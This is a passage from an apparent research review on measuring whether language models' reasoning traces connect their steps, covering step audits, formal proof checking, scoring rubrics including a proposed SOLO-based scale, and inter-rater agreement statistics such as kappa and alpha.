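In mathematics, the audit's balanced F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.68, while the best direct judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0.72. The audit improved on Gemma 4 and Qwen3-30B as judges but not on the two GPT-OSS models. It again rejected between 37% and 52% of good steps. DeepSeek's score fell to 0.43 on the clinical steps, so a judge's performance on mathematical proofs does not reliably predict its performance in medicine.

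### Orphans and lists

Mathematical and clinical steps also failed in different ways. Depending on the model that labelled the links, 26% to 32% of the mathematical steps were orphans and 23% to 33% were unsupported. Of the clinical steps, 38% to 46% were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning tends to fail through broken chains, and clinical reasoning through plausible claims that aren't based on the case.

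This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often models list claims instead of connecting them, but the difference between mathematics and medicine may not be entirely due to the subject. Frontier models wrote the mathematical solutions, while the small Qwen3-4B wrote all the clinical traces. The distance rule may also create orphans in medicine, because it removes only implied links and clinical traces rely on those more. A late step that draws on the case description but is merely plausible can easily lose its support.

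An orphan is also not quite the same as a listed step. In the listed tank trace, the audit would mark all three times as supported because they follow from the question, but it does not check whether a later step uses them. Only the last step, "So the answer is 16 minutes", is in doubt. No two of the times are enough to establish the 16, and the instructions rule out "entailment" when a step needs intermediate reasoning that the premises lack, so a strict labeller would make the answer an orphan. A lenient labeller could instead label the step from the question and the 48 minutes to the 16 as "implied", which is for steps that still need a missing link. The audit would then accept the whole list.

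Limiting support to two premises can also miss a real combination. If the listed trace included the line of fractions that produces the 16, that line would combine all three of the times, so no two of them would be enough to support it.

### Translating a trace into logic

A theorem prover can replace the model's judgement of each link with a proof. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a tool that uses GPT-4o to translate the given facts, the steps and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, then tests whether a statement follows from others by assuming it is false and searching for a contradiction.

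MATP first tests each step against the given facts and labels it true, false or unknown. It then checks whether the true steps prove the conclusion without the given facts. If the answer is right and every step is true but the steps do not prove the answer, MATP classifies the trace as T3. In one example, the question was whether Fiona is not big, but GPT-3.5's steps correctly showed that Anne is big.

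T3 sounds like a class for listed traces, but it contains traces that fail on sufficiency. Consider this list:

> Bob is smart. Smart things are green. Green things are white. So Bob is white.

An integrated version would add "So Bob is green" after the second sentence. MATP would put both versions in its best class, T1, because the first three statements of the list prove the conclusion whether or not the text combines them. When MATP collects the true steps, it also skips any step implied by those it has already collected. It would therefore drop "Bob is green", the step that combines earlier statements, and test the same three statements in both cases.

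Another gap in the published procedure is that MATP can use a statement to prove itself. If a trace contained only "Bob is quiet. Bob is white", and both statements followed from the given facts, MATP would count "Bob is white" as a true step and then use that step to prove "Bob is white".

MATP is better at judging individual steps. Zheng and colleagues checked its labels by hand on 600 answers from three sets of logic problems. Its F1 scores averaged 94 and 91 on two sets with simple, formulaic sentences and 84 on FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, prompted to judge the steps directly, averaged between 38 and 61. In a separate test on 200 traces, some deliberately damaged, MATP almost always identified the right class.

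The translation is the weak point. Across 10,830 answers from ten models, MATP could not analyse about 1% of those in the two simpler sets and 32% of those in FOLIO. Some translations left out a fact, and others read "either a plant or an animal" as allowing both. To catch bad translations, MATP compares Vampire's result for the conclusion with the known answer. If they differ, GPT-4o translates everything again, up to three attempts in all. This check doesn't work for open-ended questions, because they have no known answer.

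### What a proof checker guarantees

The translation problem disappears if the model writes its reasoning in a formal notation from the start. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave models notations simple enough to explain in a prompt. In the simplest, each inference names a conclusion and the statements it comes from. Given P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", a model could prove R in two lines:

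> Q from P, (P ==> Q)
>
> R from Q, (Q ==> R)

The checker accepts a line if every statement after "from" is a given fact, a current assumption or an earlier result that still applies, and if the conclusion follows from those statements. A program tests the second condition by checking that the statements cannot all be true while the conclusion is false.

Together, these tests give the guarantee that Kohli and colleagues try to approximate with their audit. If the checker accepts a proof, following the named premises back from its conclusion always leads to the given facts, or to an assumption that the proof made temporarily and then dealt with properly. A claim like the third pump cannot appear in an accepted proof. The arrows are also exact, because the proof's author wrote them down and no other model had to guess them.

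The guarantee doesn't cover unused steps. After the first line above, a model could write "(Q | R) from Q", meaning that Q or R is true, and never mention it again, and the checker would still accept the proof. It would also accept "R from P, Q, (Q ==> R)", although this line doesn't need P. Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of premises would exclude the extra P, because it requires every premise to be necessary. Calculating a checked proof's support share would show whether the proof uses all its steps, this time without errors from a model that draws the graph.

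A proof can use every step and still be longer than necessary. For one problem, Vampire produced a proof that starts by assuming the goal is false. It then derives 15 results, the last of which is the goal itself, and concludes from the contradiction that the goal is true. The 15 results already prove the goal, so the assumption is unnecessary. But every result leads to the conclusion, so the support share would be 1. Four models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, found a direct proof with eight steps.

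A checker also doesn't ensure that the steps are small enough to show how the argument works. At first, OpenAI's models wrote one-line "proofs" that derived the goal from all the given facts at once. These were logically valid but explained nothing, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou limited each line to five premises. If such a checker could do arithmetic, it would accept "16 minutes from 20, 30 and 48 minutes". The model would have to name the three times, which the listed trace does not do, but it could still leave out the fractions. A stricter notation in the same study allows only basic rules of inference, so the model has to show more of its working.

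Rejection is also weak evidence that an argument is disconnected. In the stricter notation, the checker rejected one Gemini 2.5 Pro proof because the model got the grouping of a series of "and"s wrong, although the strategy it gave was sound. On 300 harder problems in the simpler notation, one DeepSeek model's score rose from 8% to 21% when the checker repaired minor syntax errors. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 72% with these repairs, though stronger models have since come out.

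### Why open-ended reasoning is hard to check formally

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal language, and a translator can repair an argument without noting the change. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and made a subtly false version of each. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and another model tried to prove or refute the translations.

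All four systems trained specially for this kind of translation often turned false steps into provable statements. One false step concerned a number x for which 3ˣ = 5. The translator made x a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies the equation, any conclusion about x follows. On the three harder sets of problems, Goedel, the specialised system that best preserved correct steps, was also the most likely to make false ones provable. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often.

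Cornish and colleagues tested false steps, not missing connections, but a translator that repairs a false claim might also supply a missing connection. In their set-up, another model had already labelled which earlier steps each step depended on. Lean could confirm that a step followed from those premises, but not that the original text had used them.

Clinical reasoning poses a deeper problem because most useful medical advice doesn't follow from the facts by logic alone. A mild varicocele and the absence of warning signs, for example, don't entail that a doctor should reassure the patient. A theorem prover would label that advice "unknown" unless someone first wrote down the medical knowledge and values that justify it. Writing these down would mean settling in advance much of what the physicians and the model disagreed about. The "implied" label avoids this, but then a language model again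 has to judge whether the facts support the advice.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A model rewrites a mathematical proof as modules, each of which states its premises, conclusion and argument. A graph without loops records which modules rely on which others. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the ones it relies on are correct. In one olympiad proof, a module established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later module used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The check caught the mistake because the two statements appeared next to each other.

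On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, this method and a direct judge each found about 90% of the wrong steps when GPT-5.4 mini ran them eight times, but this method raised fewer false alarms. As with translation into Lean, a model could add a connection that the original lacked when it rewrites a solution. Barkallah and colleagues therefore include an optional round in which the model compares the two versions and corrects any differences. They also point out that a rewrite could put a whole complex proof into a single module, and the checker would still have to check it all at once.

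## Writing a rubric for integration

Formal checkers cannot process most reasoning traces, so researchers often have a person or a model score them with a rubric. Many rubrics include a scale for coherence or logical flow. A trace that reads smoothly can score well on such a scale even if it doesn't combine its steps.

### Why "coherence, 1 to 5" is not enough

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric with four scales adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored each trace from 1 to 5 on every scale.

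| Scale | What earns a 5 | Some reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Complete consistency, always on topic | Contradictions, unjustified leaps, an unjustified final answer |
| Utility | Every step necessary and correct | Wrong calculations, repetition, steps that lead nowhere |
| Coherence | Each step follows naturally from the one before | Abrupt transitions, missing connecting logic |
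| Factuality | Every statement accurate and grounded in the problem | Invented facts, a misread question |

"Faithfulness" in this rubric means internal consistency, not a match between the trace and the model's computation.

The coherence scale covers both how the text reads and how the argument works. These can come apart, as they do when the listed tank trace gains some linking words:

> First, pump A alone would fill the tank in 20 minutes. Similarly, pump B alone would fill it in 30 minutes. However, the leak would empty a full tank in 48 minutes. Taking all of this into account, the answer is 16 minutes.

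This version reads better than the original but contains no new inference. The last sentence introduces a combination but doesn't carry it out. A rater following the rubric could give it a 4 or 5 for its transitions, or a 2 for its missing logic. A 3 is just as unclear, because it could go to a smooth list or to a clumsy but complete argument.

The description of a 5 also suits reasoning in which each step builds on the last better than reasoning that combines separate results. Suppose a trace works out that the pumps add 1,200 litres an hour, then that the leak removes 300, and then subtracts. The second step doesn't follow from the first, and it shouldn't, because the two results are only combined in the third.

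Pathak and colleagues found that coherence scores added little information to the other scales. Across 54 combinations of model and question set, average scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four scales (a correlation of 0.994). Overlapping instructions probably explain some of this, since a line like "So the answer is 16 minutes" could lose points for both faithfulness, as an unjustified answer, and coherence, as missing logic. Averages can also hide differences between single traces. Some traces by the model Phi-4-Reasoning scored 5 for factuality but 2 on the other scales because they repeated themselves after solving the problem.

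The study's main finding is that models with equal accuracy can differ widely in reasoning quality. The Filtered Reasoning Score averages the four scales over the most confident tenth of a model's traces. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two 7-billion-parameter models each got 63.6% of the answers right, but their scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100. It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from missing connections. One low-scoring trace in the paper contradicted itself, which is a different fault from listing steps without connecting them. It gave the greatest common factor of two numbers as 4, then as 12, and repeated the calculation by several methods before reaching the right answer.

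### What other rubrics measure

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that a coherence scale mixes. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the answer, apart from trivial steps. Each is scored from 0 to 4. The rater's instructions include graded examples, such as these three answers to a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

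| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| I must compute √25 = 5. | 4 | 2 |
| √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The same calculation, introduced by "By the Pythagorean theorem" | 4 | 4 |

The listed tank trace would also be fully legible, but it should lose points for coverage because adding and subtracting three fractions is not trivial. Of the published scales discussed here, coverage comes closest to detecting a list.

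But coverage measures whether the reasoning is present, not whether the trace connects it to the answer. One example in the instructions solves the triangle correctly, then discards the solution in favour of a made-up "Newton's law of triangles", and still scores 4. A trace with an explicit statement that its multiple-choice answer is a guess also scores 4. These rules suit the scale's purpose, which is to help people notice bad reasoning by reading it, but they would be odd rules for judging an argument.

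Emmons and colleagues applied the scales to five models' correct answers to difficult questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater. Average coverage scores ranged from 95% to 99% of the maximum. This may mean that traces rarely omit essential reasoning when a model solves a hard problem, but a capable rater could have filled gaps without noticing them. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that which steps a trace can skip depends on the rater's ability.

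*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish average legibility scores on a 0–4 scale, and reports that Google DeepMind already does something similar. These scores can show whether traces are still in readable language, but not whether they are integrated, because a list of unconnected steps can also be readable.

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) starts from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim and a warrant explains why they support it. In these terms, the listed trace has data (the three times) and a claim (the 16) but no warrant.

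The TRACE score, however, doesn't require a warrant. The method works in four steps:

1. A small language model gives each sentence one or more of eight labels, or none. Six come from Toulmin (claim, data, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal), and two cover self-monitoring and evaluation.
2. State validity, V, is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of approved labels and pairs of labels.
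3. Transition coherence, C, compares the numbers of good and bad moves between neighbouring sentences: C = ½ × ((good − bad) ÷ all + 1).
4. The final score is 0.7V + 0.3C.

If the labels for the listed trace are data, data, data and claim, all four are approved and V is 1. The move from data to claim is good and the other two moves are neutral, so C is 0.67 and the score is 0.90. No model in the study averaged more than 0.77 on any set of questions, though real traces are longer and contain more hesitation. The integrated trace could score lower than the listed one because its last sentence gives both a reason and a conclusion. If that sentence is labelled warrant and claim, it gets only 0.5 for validity, since that pair is not on the approved list.

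Kim and Yang's main result is a correlation of 0.74 between average TRACE scores and accuracy, across seven models and 39 question sets. They chose which moves to count as good or bad by trying many combinations and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy, which probably explains part of the correlation. Hard questions may also contribute to it by causing both hesitation and wrong answers. Within each of six subject areas, correct traces scored on average only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones.

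Two traces in the paper show how the score can reward confidence over integration. One, a confident argument for a wrong answer about oxygen, scored 0.86. The other correctly diagnosed a patient who had been ill for six weeks but scored 0.42, because it was full of phrases like "could be" and "likely". Kim and Yang attribute the correct diagnosis to recall rather than systematic deduction. But the trace showed integration despite its hesitant wording, since it compared the six weeks with the time limits for two disorders and ruled out a third because the case mentioned no stressful event. The labelling model was also least accurate at identifying warrants, the label that matters most for integration.

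*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and scores each as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2). "Decomposition and integration" is a single element, so a 1 could mean that a trace divided a problem into parts but never put them together. Another element, logical coherence, means consistency, so the listed tank trace would satisfy it.

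Kargupta and colleagues applied the scheme to about 192,000 model traces. On open-ended problems, the models used a narrower range of elements, although success on those problems was associated with a wider range. Logical coherence was only weakly associated with success, and because it appeared in 91% of traces, a criterion based on it can't do much to separate good traces from bad ones. Knowledge alignment (fitting the reasoning to the subject's concepts) appeared in 20% of traces and was more strongly associated with success.

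*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) proposes scoring how ideas clash and combine. Its method, SIEV, takes a model through a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, and assesses whether the model holds up under challenge, adapts to conflict and brings competing views together. GPT-5-chat lost more than 40 points out of 100 on school maths problems under this method. That drop doesn't show how often the model fails to combine its steps, because a model could also lose points by giving up a correct answer under pressure. The tank problem also needs a different kind of combination, since its three flows don't conflict and only have to be added and subtracted.

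### Choosing the format

A rubric can give one overall level or several separate scores. Separate scores can show why a trace did badly, but averaging them loses that information. Pathak and colleagues subtract 1 from each score, divide by 4 and take the average. If the listed tank trace earned 3 for faithfulness, 4 for utility, 3 for coherence and 5 for factuality, its average would be 0.69. A well-connected trace that misread pump B's rate might earn 5, 3, 5 and 2, which also averages 0.69, even though its fault is a false number rather than a missing inference. It is better to report integration as its own level, next to separate judgements of support and correctness.

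Raters can score each trace on its own or choose the better of two. Comparing pairs is useful for detecting small differences, because raters don't need to agree on what a score of 3 means. But the better trace in a pair may still only list correct steps without connecting them. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and comparing every pair among 20 traces takes 190 judgements.

A general question such as "Which is better?" also leads raters to judge all of a response's qualities at once. Kim and Yang had GPT-4.1 pick the better of two models' responses, then checked whether the winner also had the higher TRACE score. It did in 64% of the maths comparisons and in 50% of the creative writing comparisons, where 50% is no better than chance. To compare traces for integration, a rater needs a narrower question, such as which trace better shows how its results produce the answer.

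Criteria can be general or specific to a task. General criteria let researchers compare scores across subjects, but raters have to work out what a solution needs to combine. With specific criteria, raters know this in advance, but researchers have to write new criteria for each question. A workable compromise is to define the levels in general terms and briefly list what each question requires the solver to combine. This list is harder to write for open-ended questions, which may have several good solutions that combine different things.

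Anchor examples are sample traces with agreed scores. Pathak and colleagues' instructions to their rater describe each score only in words. For example, a 3 for coherence means "Some disjointed steps but overall progression". Kargupta and colleagues provide an example for each of their three levels. Their triangle examples are especially useful because they all answer the same question and differ mainly in the quality raters are scoring. If the high-scoring examples were also longer or more polished, raters could learn to reward those traits instead.

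### A rubric based on SOLO

The SOLO levels are a natural starting point because they place the tank trace that only lists its steps (multistructural) below the one that connects them (relational). A limited search found no study that assigns SOLO levels to the traces models write when solving problems themselves.

Ling and Yu (2026), in *ToST*, come close. They built an AI maths tutor and tested it on students simulated by GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-5 assigned SOLO levels to the students' solutions before and after tutoring. But they define the levels by the methods a student considers, not by how well the steps of a solution fit together. A multistructural answer contains several methods, and a relational one integrates them. The integrated tank trace would not be relational, because it uses only one method. After tutoring, 73.3% of multistructural answers became relational and 17.8% became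 unistructural. Ling and Yu consider some of these drops to unistructural helpful, because the student had settled on one approach.

Researchers have applied other educational schemes to traces. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies parts of traces by six kinds of thinking, including remembering, applying and evaluating. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels sentences by the phases of mathematical problem-solving. Both describe what a step does, but a trace could analyse and evaluate several points without joining any of them.

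The rubric below is an illustration and has not been validated. Its questions are about observable features of a trace, and they need careful wording. For example, the integrated tank trace would fail the question "Which step uses two earlier results?" because none of its steps does. The 15, for instance, comes from one earlier result (20) and one given number (5). If given numbers also count, all three times in the listed trace pass, because each comes from 240 and a rate.

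To avoid this, the person preparing the rubric first lists the points that a solution must join. In the tank problem, these are pump A's flow, pump B's flow and the leak. The rater then answers four questions:

1. Which steps join two or more of these points, directly or through an earlier result?
2. If you delete a step, does a later step lose something it refers to?
3. Does the trace state how all the points combine to give the answer?
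4. Does any step go unused?

The answers lead to a level.

| Level | SOLO term | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prestructural | The trace contains no relevant point. |
| 1 | Unistructural | The trace contains one relevant point. |
| 2 | Multistructural | The trace contains several relevant points, but no step joins them. |
| 3 | Between multistructural and relational | At least one step joins some of the points, but the trace does not state the full combination. |
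| 4 | Relational | The trace states how all the points combine to give the answer. |

Level 3 is an addition to SOLO for traces like this one:

> Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute, so without the leak they would fill the tank in 12 minutes. The leak would empty a full tank in 48 minutes. So the answer is 16 minutes.

Every statement in the trace is true, and the 12 and the 48 are enough to get the answer, because 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16. The trace combines the pumps with each other but never with the leak.

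| Question | Listed trace | Borderline trace | Integrated trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps join points? | None | The 20 joins the pumps | The 20 joins the pumps; the 15 adds the leak |
| What breaks if a step is deleted? | Nothing | Without the 20, the 12 has no source | Without the 20, "5 of those" refers to nothing; without the 15, the division has no source |
| Is the full combination stated? | No | No | Yes |
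| Which steps go unused? | 20, 30 and 48 minutes | 12 and 48 minutes | None |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The version of the list with linking words gets the same answers as the original and stays at level 2.

The deletion test checks whether later sentences refer to the deleted step. In the listed trace, no later sentence refers to the 48 minutes, so deleting them breaks nothing in the text, even though the other two times alone don't imply 16. A rater who asked whether the answer still followed would be testing sufficiency instead.

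Unused steps, such as a final check, don't lower the level by themselves. The third question already covers traces that fail to use a necessary point. The fourth question helps the rater explain a low level. Correctness needs its own score, because a well-connected trace that misreads pump B's rate is still at level 4. The rubric leaves out SOLO's extended abstract level, since a solution shouldn't lose points for answering only the question it was given.

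A first test of the rubric could follow Emmons and colleagues, who checked their scales on altered traces. Removing an important step lowered the coverage score, often without much effect on legibility. Researchers could similarly remove only the combining steps from good traces, which should lower the integration level. They could also add linking words to traces that only list steps, and check that the level doesn't rise. They would also need to check whether different raters choose the same level.

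### Unclear boundaries and terse experts

The boundaries between SOLO levels can be vague. Northwestern University's guide lists "combine" and "do algorithms" among the verbs for multistructural answers, and "relate" and "apply" among those for relational ones. The integrated tank trace does all four, so a rater can't determine its level from the verbs and has to check whether later steps use earlier ones. Even with the rubric above, raters can still disagree about which points a solution must join and whether a trace has joined them clearly enough.

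Some questions also need no integration. The same guide gives "What is the capital of France?" as a unistructural question. Its multistructural example asks for the major powers in the First World War and the key foreign policy of each, and a list answers that well. In the study by Kargupta and colleagues, more than a quarter of the text questions required only factual recall. A low level on such questions does not reflect badly on the model, so raters should mark these questions "not applicable" before scoring. Otherwise, a model's average level could fall just because a test contained more factual questions.

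A short trace can still show how its parts combine. The one-line solution "240 ÷ (12 + 8 − 5) = 16" reaches level 4 because it shows how the three flows combine. This responds to another objection, that a rubric for integration could favour long-winded beginners over experts, who leave out what their readers can supply.

Kargupta and colleagues recorded a person working out whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The person said the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the remaining squares can't match up. The explanation took 166 tokens, compared with 7,632 for DeepSeek-R1. The spoken solution is rough and leaves out some details, but it states how the two facts combine.

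The objection is stronger when a trace omits the combination itself. An engineer who reads three filling and emptying times might convert them to rates and add them unprompted, while a pupil might not know where to start. A rubric should therefore name its intended reader, as the coverage scale does, and give an example of an inference that reader can supply. If the reader is an engineer, the rubric's writer could decide that the listed trace needs no further explanation. The trace would then be adequate for its reader, but it should stay at level 2.

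## Agreement between human raters

A rubric for integration is useful only if raters usually give the same trace the same level. To check this, researchers have two or more raters score the same traces independently, then compare their agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that both raters label the same way. Suppose two raters, A and B, label each of 100 traces as listed or integrated.

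| | B: integrated | B: listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: integrated | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: listed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 traces, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each rater labels 80% of the traces "integrated". Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would both choose "integrated" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "listed" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68.

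Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieve:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is chance agreement. The example gives (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa is low because listed traces are rare in this sample. If the raters had agreed on 40 integrated and 40 listed traces and disagreed on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of those integrated, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60.

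A kappa of 0.375 may seem harsh for two people who agree four times out of five, but most of their agreement is about integrated traces. Specific agreement shows this by looking at one category at a time:

specific agreement = 2 × traces both raters put in the category ÷ (A's total + B's total)

Category-specific agreement is 140/160 = 0.875 for integrated traces and 20/40 = 0.50 for listed ones. When one rater calls a trace listed, the other agrees only half the time. This is a serious problem in a study meant to identify listed traces, and raw agreement doesn't show it because it combines both categories.

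The number of categories also affects chance agreement. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people classified 88 software engineering papers. They agreed on 65.9% when choosing among 22 research problems and on 86.4% when choosing among three kinds of research. The kappas were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680, because chance agreement was about 9% with 22 categories and about 58% with three.

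### Ordered levels and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On the five-level rubric, a trace that gets a 2 from one rater and a 3 from the other counts the same as one that gets a 0 and a 4. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses a common version with squared distances:

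κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_uv O_uv) ÷ (Σ w_uv E_uv)

w_uv = (u − v)² ÷ (L − 1)²

O_uv is the share of traces that one rater puts at level u and the other at level v, E_uv is the share expected by chance, and L is the number of levels. With five levels, a disagreement between ratings of 2 and 3 has a weight of 1/16, one between 2 and 4 has a weight of 1/4, and one between 0 and 4 has a weight of 1.

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 traces, and each gives level 2 to 20 traces, level 3 to 30 and level 4 to 50. Plain kappa is 0.68 however they disagree on the other 20. Weighted kappa is 0.84 if they are one level apart on all 20, and 0.34 if they are two levels apart on all 20.

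For integration scores, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 2 and 3 no more than one between 0 and 1, even though the line between 2 and 3 separates lists from traces that combine something. Raters could regularly disagree about which traces are lists and still get a high weighted kappa, so a study should also report plain kappa for that distinction.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

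α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can weight disagreements by how far apart the ratings are. In the first example, the pool contains 160 "integrated" labels and 40 "listed" ones. Two labels drawn at random from it differ with probability 2 × 160 × 40 ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 0.322, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.322 ≈ 0.38, almost the same as kappa.

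There is no natural cut-off for good agreement. Coleman (2017), in *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, lists the usual conventions. Krippendorff considers an alpha of 0.800 good and 0.667 the lowest acceptable value. A popular scale for kappa calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Kappa and alpha are often nearly equal for two raters, so a result of 0.65 would be substantial by one convention and too low by the other.

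### Agreement on steps and links

Chu and colleagues, who had two annotators label each response for support, alignment and closure, reported agreement before a third person settled the disputes.

| Judgement | Share with the commoner label | Raw agreement | Alpha | Specific agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step supported? | 90.0% | 95.1% | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| Is the trace aligned? | 94.0% | 97.1% | 0.739 | 0.755 |
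| Does it establish its answer (closure)? | 94.1% | 97.7% | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| Is the answer correct? | 81.4% | 99.7% | 0.990 | 0.992 |

Annotators found 94% of the traces aligned, and random labels in that proportion would match about 89% of the time, so the 97.1% raw agreement on alignment is only about 8 percentage points above chance. The alphas for support, alignment and closure are acceptable by Krippendorff's convention but not good. They are also somewhat uncertain, even with 2,598 responses. The 95% confidence interval for alignment runs from 0.677 to 0.796.

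Despite the high raw agreement, 823 responses (31.7%) went to the adjudicator. In 595 of them, the annotators disagreed about whether a step had support. Only 76 involved a dispute about alignment and 59 about closure. Responses had nearly five substantive steps on average, and a dispute over any one step sent the whole response to adjudication. Asking raters to judge every possible link in a trace is likely to produce many more disputes than asking for a single overall level.

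Lee and colleagues reported higher agreement in ReasoningFlow, with an alpha of 0.885 for the types of 1,657 steps and 0.919 for arrows across 122,630 pairs of steps. Probably only 2% or 3% of those pairs have an arrow, judging by the 1.3 to 2.0 arrows per step in the later automatic graphs, so two raters who drew no arrows would agree on nearly every pair. Alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance, so a value of 0.919 means that the raters mostly drew the same arrows and gave them the same labels.

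Several features of the study made the raters' task easier. The raters were four of the researchers who wrote the paper, so they probably knew the scheme much better than an outsider with a written guide would. One of them had already split the traces into steps, so the raters could not disagree about where a step begins. They were also judging structure as it was expressed in the text, often through explicit phrases like "let me double-check". Chu and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had to check claims against supplied passages, which had a median length of about 1,700 words for one set of questions.

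Many of the disagreements in ReasoningFlow would also matter little for integration. One rater classed "Given that Z is the midpoint, we can use the midpoint formula" as reasoning and another as planning. This difference can change an arrow's label from "infer" to "execute" even when both raters agree that the steps are connected.

Agreement on links can be much lower when raters also have to identify the components being linked. Three annotators marked up school essays for *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024). Their alpha was 0.81 for the components of each argument but 0.58 for the relations between components. The paper attributes part of the difference to earlier disagreements about the components.

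None of the raters in these studies judged whether a trace as a whole connects its steps. The closest evidence comes from teachers and researchers who assigned SOLO levels to students' work.

### Agreement on SOLO levels

Measured agreement on SOLO levels varies widely. Coleman's review includes three results, all correlations between two raters: 0.60 for 17 students' term papers, 0.66 for 11 students' answers to case studies, and 0.49 for 79 students' answers to an open-ended question. A correlation requires only that raters put answers in a similar order, so they may have chosen the same level less often than these figures suggest. In the study with 79 students, one rater marked the answers twice, and the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.71, so some of the disagreement between raters may come from individual raters marking inconsistently.

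Researchers in computing education often use the SOLO taxonomy to score students' explanations of code. In *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy* (2008), Clear, Whalley and colleagues classified a line-by-line description as multistructural and a statement of the code's overall purpose as relational. Three raters scored 14 students' answers to three questions. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank items on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.962 for the first question, 0.553 for the second and 0.605 for the third.

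These figures are limited evidence of agreement. In the first round, when raters could assign several codes to an answer, all three agreed on 8 of 13 answers to the first question, 1 of 14 to the second and none of 10 to the third. Adding a fourth rater lowered W for the first question from 0.962 to 0.768. With so few answers, one rater can change the result considerably.

The raters' reasons for disagreeing would also apply to reasoning traces. If someone keeps deleting details from a multistructural answer, there is no clear point at which it becomes unistructural. A phrase could also seem empty to one rater and meaningful to another. One program printed a square of asterisks, and a student wrote that it prints an asterisk followed by an empty line a specified number of times. One rater called this answer multistructural, another called it multistructural or unistructural, and the third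 called it relational.

Two later studies with clear categories had higher agreement. For *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025), two researchers sorted 200 explanations of code for each of two questions as multistructural, relational or incorrect, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.79 for assigning SOLO levels to prompts in which students described a piece of code.

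Mathematics is closer to the tank problem. Fernandez and Guzon (2025), in *A SOLO Taxonomy-based rubric for assessing conceptual understanding in applied calculus*, added intermediate levels to the five main ones and scored 57 students' answers to two questions. Their weighted kappas were 0.659 and 0.667, but each came from only six solutions, three scored by one extra rater and three by another, which is far too few to show that the rubric is reliable. Raters had the most trouble telling neighbouring levels apart. On one question, almost three-quarters of the answers fell between multistructural and relational, which is where level 3 sits in the integration rubric. If most traces end up at level 3, the rubric will do little to distinguish them.

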